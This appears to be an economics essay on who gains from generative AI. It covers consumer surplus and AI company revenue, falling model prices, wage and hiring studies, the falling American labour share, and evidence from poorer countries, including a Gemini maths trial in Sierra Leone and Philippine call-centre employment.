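Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with company revenue of $14.2 billion, which would mean that about 92% of the combined sum goes to users. The revenue figure is the research firm Gartner's July 2025 forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models that year. It was far too low for early 2026, when OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion, according to a chart in the AI Index. By August, the two companies' combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year and the whole generative AI market was near $200 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

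That revenue is more than the $183 billion of surplus, but it includes sales to businesses and foreigners, while the surplus covers only American users. A fairer comparison uses a rough ceiling on what individuals pay for ChatGPT. If all 100 million paying customers paid $20 a month, they would spend $24 billion a year worldwide, about an eighth of the American surplus.

Users would still gain even if the survey overstates the surplus several times over, so the strong claim that only AI firms and their investors gain is false. The weaker claim, that those firms and investors gain more than users do, still holds, at least per person. A typical American user gains under $140 a year and the average user about $1,500, whereas each of Anthropic's founders owns shares worth about $20 billion.

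### How much innovators usually keep

Brynjolfsson and colleagues see a similar pattern in Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created. But that estimate counts only profit above an ordinary return, so it isn't directly comparable to the AI companies' revenue.

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) describes how Nordhaus applied this result to the internet boom. If technology companies could keep 90% of the value they created, their market value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept the same fraction as past innovators, it should have risen by only $400 billion. Investors in AI may also be overestimating how much of the value AI companies will keep.

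There are two good reasons to think AI companies could keep more than 2.2%. First, their fixed costs are high. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to the AI Index, and few imitators can raise that much. Second, there are few suppliers. You and Bye think OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of the frontier market, and that every other company specialising in developing models has less than $1 billion in annual revenue. Google, which has other businesses to pay for its models, competes with both.

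Neither reason guarantees high profits. Once a company has paid to train a model, it gains from any customer who pays more than they cost to serve, so a few rivals with large fixed costs can still compete on price.

### Falling prices and open-weight models

So far, prices have behaved more as Nordhaus's result would suggest. AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Token prices can mislead, because newer models often produce many more tokens before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running whole tests in science, mathematics and programming, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025.

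Among the models that offered the best value, that cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two. Epoch AI had previously found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it used prices per token and included earlier years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

The newest models have not become cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices for the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while those for flagship models showed almost no trend. Falling prices therefore greatly benefit people who are happy with last year's abilities, but those who always need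 the best model may end up paying more.

Open-weight models push prices down because any company with suitable chips can offer them, and competition keeps their price near the cost of computing. They cost about 90% less than comparable closed models, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis. Once an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, customers have a cheap alternative. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that such competition caused a sudden drop in the price of mid-range closed models, though they attribute most of the overall fall to better algorithms.

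Many customers stay with closed models anyway. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of tokens despite costing six times as much on average as open ones. Their data came from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, and covered just under 1% of the market. If customers who can switch this easily still mostly pay the higher price, the makers of closed models have some power over prices, whether because their models are better or because customers trust them more.

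That power has limits. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as increasingly caught in a price war with Chinese competitors. Anthropic has repeatedly put off moving its Fable 5 model to costlier usage-based pricing, according to Tech Brew's *Maybe you don’t need the brand name AI*

### Whether investors are paying for the users' gains

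Today's prices may be low only because investors are covering the companies' losses. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's loss was much smaller, at $567 million on $17 billion of revenue.

OpenAI's losses can't account for most of the measured surplus. Even if its whole loss, about $44 billion a year, were a subsidy to American consumers, subtracting it from the $183 billion would leave $139 billion. The loss also overstates the subsidy to current users, because much of OpenAI's spending goes on developing future models.

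A flat fee would not take most of this surplus either. If every AI company began charging $20 a month, no free user would lose more than $20 a month, because anyone who valued the tools at less could stop using them, and the average user values them at $124.50. The companies could take much more by charging heavy users higher prices, since a small group gets most of the value. That would work only if those users had no good cheaper alternative, so how much of the surplus users keep depends largely on competition.

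Free versions could also get worse. In June 2026, free users could send ten messages every five hours to ChatGPT's default model before they were switched to a weaker one, according to New England Public Media. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, expected OpenAI to keep offering a free version of ChatGPT, but he would not promise a free version of its eventual successor, an assistant that acts on its own and may cost much more to run.

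Advertising can also pay for free use. OpenAI began testing ads on ChatGPT in February 2026 and promised that the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. If ads did skew the answers, users might not notice, and a survey of how much they value the tool would then not measure the harm.

### Which users gain

Richer and better educated Americans are more likely to use AI. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports Census figures showing that 77% of adults in households earning at least $150,000 had used it in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000. The figure was 75% for people with a bachelor's degree and 33% for people who had not finished high school. Among those who had used AI, 53% of the richer group said it made them more productive, compared with 30% of the poorer group.

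Income matters less among people who already use AI. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, richer users were slightly more likely to refuse a given payment, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how people used AI. How often people used AI best predicted how much they valued it.

Education may also be a poor guide to which individuals adopt AI. In a survey of nearly 14,000 workers, age, education and occupation had little to do with whether a worker adopted AI, while time spent experimenting with it mattered much more. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the survey to researchers at the Federal Reserve. Its findings are compatible with the Census figures, since two groups can have different averages even when people differ more within each group.

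Measuring benefits in dollars probably understates what poorer users gain. Someone behind on the rent may give up a tool for $50 when a lawyer who finds it equally useful would not. AI use is also spread much more evenly between rich and poor than share ownership is. Adults in the richest group of households are less than twice as likely to use AI as those in the poorest. When share prices rise, a household in the richest 1% gains over 2,000 times as much as one in the poorer half.

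### Costs to people who are not customers

The surplus estimate leaves out any harm to other people. Data centres use a lot of electricity. If a utility builds power lines for them and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for AI whether they use it or not. Lichtenberg cites a Politico poll in which the share of Americans who believed that data centres raise electricity bills grew from 43% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in July. The poll doesn't show whether data centres actually raised bills, which also rise for other reasons, such as fuel prices and repairs to old power lines.

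Electricity bills would have to rise by about $114 a month for each of 134 million households to cancel out the $183 billion surplus. That increase is most of what a typical household pays for electricity. The true cost is probably far smaller, but a household that never uses AI and pays $5 more a month is still worse off, however large the total surplus is.

Writers and artists lose out in a different way, because AI companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's work, mostly without paying for it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had already ruled that training AI on books was fair use, which requires no payment to the author.

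People who publish online can also lose their audience. Looking for information was the most common use of AI in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, at 84% of users. If a chatbot supplies a recipe that someone would otherwise have found on a cook's website, the user saves a minute but the cook loses advertising income. The surplus estimate includes the time saved but not the lost income. If enough cooks stop publishing, users will eventually lose too, because chatbots will have fewer new recipes to draw on.

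## How employers and workers in rich countries divide the gains

An accountant who saves an hour a day by using AI might go home early or get a raise, but might just as easily get more work.

The best-known early evidence that AI makes workers faster comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,172 customer-support agents who worked for a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

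Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Fewer new agents quit. Agents also stayed faster than before when the software was down, so they had learned something from using it.

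Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on wages or on how many people the company hired, so they couldn't tell who received the gain. The best agents may even have been left worse off. AI systems of this kind learn from the conversations of skilled workers, and an employer whose newcomers catch up in two months has less reason to pay extra for experience. The researchers ask whether workers should be paid for the data they supply.

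### Pay and hiring since ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied pay directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots are useful, including accountancy, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

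Users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed, and the gap didn't change over the next two years. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%, and they found no effect even among people who said they saved over an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. Their employers were presumably getting more or better work for the same pay, but the researchers had no company accounts after 2022 and couldn't estimate its value.

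In the United States, the clearest change is in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of a job's tasks AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. This left young employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay in exposed jobs hardly changed relative to other jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

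Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't claim that AI caused all this. When they adjusted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In a national survey that ran to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data for the same period.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. They calculate that those workplaces could account for at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. This is good evidence that firms are not already replacing juniors with chatbots. It is weaker evidence against the idea that firms have stopped hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work later, since a firm can expect that without using AI yet.

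Evidence on American wages is mixed. Lichtenberg describes a study by the investment firm Apollo, which matched records of what people use Claude for with wage data for 321 occupations. In the 11 occupations most exposed to AI, real pay grew 6.7 percentage points less after 2023 than in jobs with little exposure, with no significant change in employment. The shortfall was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and too small to measure for the best-paid quarter. Apollo estimates that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year in total, or about $4,800 each. The total is less than 0.2% of all American pay and benefits, but $4,800 is a lot for someone on a low wage. The finding is based on only 11 occupations, and anything else that held back pay in them after 2023 would look like an effect of AI.

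In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) also found that wages fell, by 4.9% in jobs highly exposed to AI relative to barely exposed ones. In a separate dataset, starting wages fell by almost 11%. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no clear link between exposure and young workers' starting pay, and *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in exposed occupations.

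Employers expect AI to have small effects on jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives around the end of 2025. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026. They expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large companies and modest growth at small ones.

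The gains look smaller when the researchers calculate them from the effects on revenue and staffing that executives reported. By that method, output per worker rose about 0.8% in high-skill services such as finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Revenue may take time to catch up, and executives may overstate the benefits of investments they approved. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed also point to bottlenecks, since AI can speed up the drafting of a document but two people still have to find a time to meet about it.

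### Labour's reported 29%

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) tries to measure how employers and workers divide the gains. It uses the fact that the same industry employs different kinds of people in different states. The oil industry in Texas, for example, has a different mix of programmers and bid writers from Oklahoma's, so AI should affect one more than the other.

Makridis and Johnston report in ProMarket that by 2024, where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 10% higher, employment 3.9% higher and total pay 4.8% higher. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between a typical industry and a distinctly exposed one. If pay starts at 60% of output, the 4.8% rise in pay is worth 2.9% of output, so workers received 29% of the extra output.

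A fraction that low reduces the labour share even while pay goes up. If the labour share starts at s₀, output grows by a fraction g, and workers receive a fraction λ of the increase, the new share is

s₁ = (s₀ + λg) / (1 + g).

Suppose output rises from 100 to 110 and the labour share starts at 55%. Workers get 29% of the extra 10, so their total pay rises from 55 to 57.9, an increase of 5.3%. Their share of output falls to about 52.6%. Everyone else's income rises from 45 to 52.1, an increase of nearly 16%. If the industry also employs 3.9% more people, pay per worker rises by only about 1.3%.

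The 29% figure may be unreliable. The abstract of the Johnston and Makridis paper gives a 7% rise in output, not 10%. If total pay still rose by 4.8%, workers would have received 41% of the increase. The article also reports that exposure lowered the labour share by five percentage points, but its own figures imply a fall of just under three, from 60% to about 57%.

Some of the other 71% replaces worn-out equipment and some goes to taxes, so the article is wrong to suggest that it is all profit. Customers may also have received part of it through lower prices, because the researchers measured real output, which leaves out price changes. If prices in the exposed industries fell by 5%, a 10% rise in real output would bring in only 4.5% more money, and a 4.8% rise in pay would leave the labour share about where it was.

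The timing also casts doubt on whether AI caused the effects, which began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston credit early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, but in 2021 only a limited group of testers could use Copilot. The pandemic could also explain some of the effects, because it favoured industries where many people could work from home. Makridis and Johnston adjust for national trends in each industry and for trends in each state, which removes much of this problem but perhaps not all.

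### Why the studies disagree

Some of these results conflict because the researchers compared different groups. Suppose AI helps software companies expand, and their competition for programmers raises every programmer's pay by 5%. Comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't would show no effect, because both groups got the raise. Comparing pay in the software industry with pay in an industry that has little use for AI would show the full 5%.

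Makridis and Johnston make this objection to Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which compared people in the same occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard anticipated it. They found that the eleven occupations' combined share of all Danish earnings and hours stayed at about 20%, which would be surprising if AI had raised pay for everyone in them. Also, 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. I think this answers the objection fairly well for Denmark up to 2024.

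Makridis and Johnston also point out that collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers, which could keep wages from changing. But most workers in the eleven occupations negotiate with their employers every year, and the Danish study found no effect on pay in software or marketing, where wages are flexible.

Comparisons between industries have the opposite weakness, because other influences on the same industries can look like effects of AI. The influences Brookings lists are over-hiring during the pandemic, remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Results can also depend on how researchers measure AI. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* (Makridis, Highfill and Samuels) uses reports of actual use instead of estimates of exposure. Output grew faster where more workers said they used AI, but the differences in employment were too imprecise to support a conclusion.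 The pattern in output did not appear in a business survey broken down only by industry.

A third kind of study follows occupations, which can shrink even inside a growing company. If a firm cuts three customer-service jobs and hires four salespeople because business is good, a study of customer service finds a loss even though the firm has added a job. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reduced demand for workers in exposed occupations, but growth at the firms that adopted it made up for most of the loss. The new jobs may also come later. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American industry data from 1978 to 1998 to explain why job losses show up before job creation. If AI follows the same course, early studies will make it look worse for workers than it turns out to be.

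### The falling American labour share

American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). Their share was about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which it is less than half.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different measure of labor's share, which covers businesses outside farming. It was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the economist Ray Perryman in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026). The share was over 64% in 2001 and 55.3% in early 2025, according to Scheid (2026). So about nine points of the eleven-point fall had happened by early 2025, most of them before generative AI reached workplaces.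 Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad, among other causes.

AI could still have caused the last 2.5 points of the fall. The executives reported a 1.8% gain for 2025 and expected 3.0% for 2026. Adding the first figure to half of the second suggests, roughly, that AI would have raised output per worker by about 3.3% by the middle of 2026. If workers received none of that gain, the formula above gives a fall of 1.8 points. If they received 29% of it, the fall is about 0.8 points, or about a third of the 2.5 points. The smaller gains calculated from revenue would explain less. These figures are imprecise because the survey's average firm doesn't represent the whole economy, but they suggest that AI in the workplace explains some of the recent fall and probably not most of it.

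The AI boom can also lower the labour share without any employer keeping the gains from an employee's work. Chipmakers' profits count as income that doesn't go to labour, and so does the depreciation of data-centre equipment. Perryman, citing the Tax Foundation, says that depreciation takes nearly 17 cents of every dollar of national income and taxes take about another 10. Excluding both, the share going to profits, interest and rents still rose from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6% recently.

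Other causes have nothing to do with AI. ITIF, a technology think tank, points out that national income includes the rent homeowners would get if they let out their homes. Rental income rose 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68%. According to Lichtenberg, Morgan Stanley attributes a $401 billion jump in profits in the second quarter of 2026 mainly to higher prices. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent rise in productivity looks more like the result of companies shedding workers they had kept on since the pandemic than of new technology.

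White-collar employment has weakened but not collapsed. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, much of it office work, grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% for employment as a whole. Even if AI caused the entire difference, it would have reduced employment in those occupations by about 2%. The sample includes only companies that survived the whole period, so it probably overstates employment growth. Clerical workers have more to worry about than most, because the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expect routine clerical jobs' share of their workforce to fall by more than 2 percentage points within three years.

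### What decides the split

A support agent might earn $20 an hour and resolve two problems an hour. If a client pays the call centre $15 per problem, the call centre takes in $30 an hour. An AI assistant that raises the agent's output by 15%, to 2.3 problems an hour, would increase that revenue to $34.50. Ignoring the cost of the assistant, there would be an extra $4.50 an hour to divide.

If nothing else changes, the call centre keeps the gain. If rival call centres have the same assistant and are short of staff, one can offer the agent $21 and still keep part of the gain, and further bidding could push the wage toward $24.50. If they compete for clients instead, the price of resolving a problem could fall toward $13, and the gain goes to the clients and perhaps their customers. If clients have a fixed number of problems, 87 agents can now do the work of 100. The other 13 need jobs, which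 makes it easier for call centres to hold down pay for those who remain.

AI can assist each worker and still replace some of them. The effect on jobs depends partly on whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper. Radiology is an encouraging case. AI now flags anomalies in scans, but American hospitals offered a record 1,451 radiology training positions in 2025, up 5.2% in a year, according to Makridis and Johnston.

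Workers generally do better in jobs where AI can't do the work without a person. Makridis and Johnston found that employment rose by about 4% in these jobs. In jobs AI could do alone, employment didn't change significantly and total pay fell slightly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that young workers' employment fell most where people used Claude to automate tasks. Where people used it to assist with their work, employment held steady or grew, especially for experienced workers.

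Pay and employment also depend on whether AI takes over the tasks that require expertise, according to a theory by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen cite. If AI does a bookkeeper's data entry and leaves the difficult judgements, fewer people can do the remaining job, so there may be fewer bookkeepers on higher pay. If AI makes the judgements and leaves the data entry, almost anyone can do the job and pay falls. Hampole and colleagues add that workers cope better when AI affects only a few of their tasks, because they can put more effort into the others.

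Workers can claim more of the gains if they can easily get another job. Makridis and Johnston found that AI exposure raised employment in states where people change jobs often and had almost no effect elsewhere. In Denmark, the earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. AI may not have caused much of that difference, since people often change occupation for better pay. But Azar and colleagues found that Americans in exposed jobs had become less likely to move to another employer, which would weaken their bargaining position.

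Unions are another source of bargaining power, but fewer than 7% of American private-sector workers belong to one. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, says workers' lack of leverage is the main reason for the record low labour share. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) likewise describes workers' bargaining position as much worse than during the labour shortages of the pandemic. Weak bargaining power can explain why workers get no raise even when a tool is useful in their work.

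### Whether wages will rise

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is the best-known sceptic. In the theory he developed with Pascual Restrepo, automation pushes wages down by reducing the need for people in the tasks it takes over. It also pushes wages up by making production cheaper, which increases demand for the tasks people still do, and it can create new tasks. Workers fare worst when a technology replaces them but saves very little. If a machine that costs $19 an hour replaces a cashier who costs $20, the economy gains only $1 for each hour of work the cashier loses.

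Acemoglu expects AI's savings to be small. Baslandze and colleagues cite his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That now looks too low, because the revenue-based gains in their survey were 0.4% to 0.8% in 2025 alone, mostly from higher total factor productivity rather than more equipment. By Acemoglu's reasoning, larger savings should be better for wages, provided that people still have valuable tasks to do.

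Other economists think pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation can cause both. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) makes the case with a simple scenario. Suppose that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of it. After ten years, output per person would have risen from 100 to about 122, and workers would receive 73. If AI raised growth to 4% a year, output per person would reach 148, and workers would be better off as long as their share stayed above 49.4%. At 3% growth, their share would have to stay above 54.4%.

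The optimists' argument therefore depends on AI producing much faster growth. Recent American figures don't yet fit that argument well. According to Texas Border Business, hourly pay and benefits rose 3.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, less than inflation. *Generative AI* (2025) raises the more pessimistic possibility that AI, unlike earlier technologies, will permanently reduce labour's importance in the economy, even if everyone who wants a job has one.

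Total pay could also grow without reaching everyone. If AI helps experienced workers earn more while companies hire fewer beginners, the national figures may look healthy even as young people struggle to find a first job.

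## What reaches people in poorer countries

Most of the evidence on who gains from AI comes from the United States and other rich countries, but most people live elsewhere. Development agencies disagree about what AI will do for them. *What will AI do to global inequality* says that the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report calls AI a lifeline for developing countries, while the United Nations Development Programme warns of a new era of rising inequality between countries.

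### Estimating the gains from records of use

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimate the value of the time that AI saves in 86 countries. Their study, an International Monetary Fund working paper from July, uses weekly samples of a million conversations with Claude. Anthropic sorts these by country and by the work task they resemble, such as modifying software or writing a press release. Claude then estimates how long a person would need for each task with and without AI. For each task in each country,

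annual gain = 52 × N × s × h × w,

where N is the number of AI conversations in the world each week, s is the share of them that concern this task in this country, h is the hours saved per conversation, and w is the local hourly wage in the occupation that normally does the task.

Modifying software, for example, makes up 4.28% of conversations worldwide. By Claude's estimate, such a job takes 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. At 800 million conversations a week and an American wage of $50.89 an hour, the saving comes to about $293 billion a year.

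Fan and Nguyen add up all the tasks using each country's own wages and get $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the 86 countries' combined GDP. High-income countries account for 96% of it. The table converts Fan and Nguyen's percentages into dollars per person, using round numbers for income.

| Countries | Gain as part of GDP | Assumed GDP per person | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 4.2% | $50,000 | $2,100 |
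| Middle-income | 0.6% | $6,000 | $36 |
| Low-income | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 |

The gap in the percentages exists mainly because people in poorer countries use AI, or at least Claude, much less. Low wages explain little of it, because GDP is also low in those countries.

Fan and Nguyen have data only on Claude, and they assume that people use other AI tools in the same countries and for the same tasks. If Ugandans mostly use ChatGPT, the figure for Uganda is too low. The data also exclude China, where Anthropic doesn't operate, and the use of Claude through companies' own software.

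The total is also very uncertain. Fan and Nguyen estimated the number of Claude conversations from outside figures on its users, then assumed that Claude has a quarter of the professional market. Other reasonable assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. They checked how much the total depends on Claude's estimates of hours saved, and it stayed between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. But that check covers only random error. If Claude consistently overestimates how long tasks take people, all the figures are too high.

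Even if the figure for time saved is correct, it doesn't measure income. The 4.2% for rich countries is more than twice the 1.8% rise in output per worker that American executives reported for 2025. Fan and Nguyen don't subtract what users pay for AI, and they don't say how workers and employers divide the gain.

They also conclude that within poor countries, nearly all the gains go to a small professional class. In the United States, professionals are 23% of workers and account for 84% of the time saved. In Tanzania, they are fewer than 5% of workers and account for almost all of it. This concentration fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. It fell faster where English is an official language, perhaps because the models were trained on more of those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents.

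The gains may be less concentrated than this, for two reasons. Anthropic sorts conversations by task, without knowing the user's job. If a Tanzanian farmer asks Claude which medicines are safe to take together, Anthropic counts the time saved as a health professional's, though the farmer got the benefit. Anthropic also protects privacy by withholding any task with too few conversations in a country. Where Claude has few users, this removes the rarer tasks and makes AI use look narrower than it is.

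### A maths trial in Sierra Leone

A trial in Sierra Leone gives more direct evidence of what AI can do for people in a very poor country. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. The researchers randomly assigned about half the classes in each school and grade to use Google's Gemini, set to guide students with questions instead of giving them answers.

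For eight weeks, teachers were to use Gemini in two of the four maths periods each week. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons.

Students in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The researchers equate this gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That estimate is high partly because students in many of those countries learn little in a normal year.

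The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. One version of the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, assumed 81 classes, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.20. With 48 classes, the same calculation gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.26, almost exactly the measured effect. Trials with barely enough participants tend to overstate the effects they detect, so a larger trial might well find a smaller gain.

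Stronger students benefited most. The results imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a student who started one below. Google's researchers say they want weaker students to benefit most, and suspect that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills hold them back.

Google has an interest in good results. Its AI laboratory led the research collaboration, one of its employees led the writing of the report, and its charitable arm helped fund the work, as did the Gates Foundation. But the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, another organisation, Fab AI, led the evaluation, and an outside consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. These precautions would have made it hard for Google to influence the scores, but not to influence the choice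 of what to test.

The trial tested a package of changes, and working in pairs, having tablets and planning lessons more carefully may all have helped. A monitor at each school also charged the devices and dealt with technical problems. A government that paid only for the software might see much smaller gains. Still, these students keep what they learned, however much Google eventually earns from schools.

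### Call centres in the Philippines and elsewhere

The Philippines has more to lose from AI than Sierra Leone does, because it sells the kind of office work that AI can increasingly do. Outsourcing employs nearly 2 million Filipinos and brings in about $40 billion a year, more than 8% of GDP, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat*.

So far the industry has kept growing. Call centres and business-process firms employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024, according to industry figures in the Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). Revenue per worker rose by about 3% over the same period. The industry association expects another 2.8% growth in 2026.

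Call-centre employment is falling worldwide. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put it at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no year-on-year falls between 2009 and the start of that run.

The Philippine and worldwide figures can both be correct. The decline began in rich countries, so the Philippines may be winning a larger share of a shrinking market. AI may even help it do so. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. The Philippine total also includes accounting and human resources work, not only call centres.

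But Revelio Labs found that call-centre employment has weakened in middle-income countries too. Before ChatGPT's release, it grew in step with other office work there. Since then it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. The timing suggests that AI is the cause but doesn't prove it.

The 60,000 extra jobs don't prove that AI has done no damage, since the industry might have hired more people without it. The economist JC Punongbayan makes this point in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), and adds that proposed American restrictions on offshoring could reduce hiring for reasons unrelated to automation.

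The outsourcing industry once aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028 and now hopes for at most 2.14 million. Daily Tribune's *IBPAP unveils 2028 strategy for AI, jobs and higher-value services* (2026) also gives a slower scenario, in which revenue rises from $40.3 billion to $43.3 billion but employment falls from 1.89 million to 1.85 million. Average pay would then have to rise by about 10% to keep workers' share of revenue the same.

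Some workers already have to do more in the same time. Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* reports that agents now have 170 seconds for tasks that used to have a limit of 200. An agent who meets the new limit does 18% more tasks an hour. If pay stays the same, the call centre or its foreign clients keep the gain.

People who leave call centres in middle-income countries rarely find a better job. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of those who move to another job go into technical support, customer success, software or data roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

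India's outsourcing industry, which employs nearly 6 million people, looks weaker. Its top IT firms added a net total of 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025/26 financial year, according to CNA.

### If cheap labour stops being an advantage

Many poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour to richer ones, first in factories and later in offices. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI threatens to reverse these countries' gains from world trade. AI tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which are often the main things poor countries have to sell. It also tends to produce a few dominant companies, mostly in rich countries.

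Suppose an American company can pay $4 to have an American answer a customer's question or $1 to have a Filipino do it. The company puts the job in Manila to save $3. If AI can do it for 50 cents, the Philippines loses the whole $1 unless its call centres can halve their price. That company saves 50 cents, and the other 50 cents goes to an AI company and its suppliers, who are probably not Filipino.

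Acemoglu (2020) argued that AI is an "inappropriate technology" for countries such as India and Brazil. Companies in rich countries design machines to save expensive labour, but in poorer countries workers are plentiful and machines are costly.

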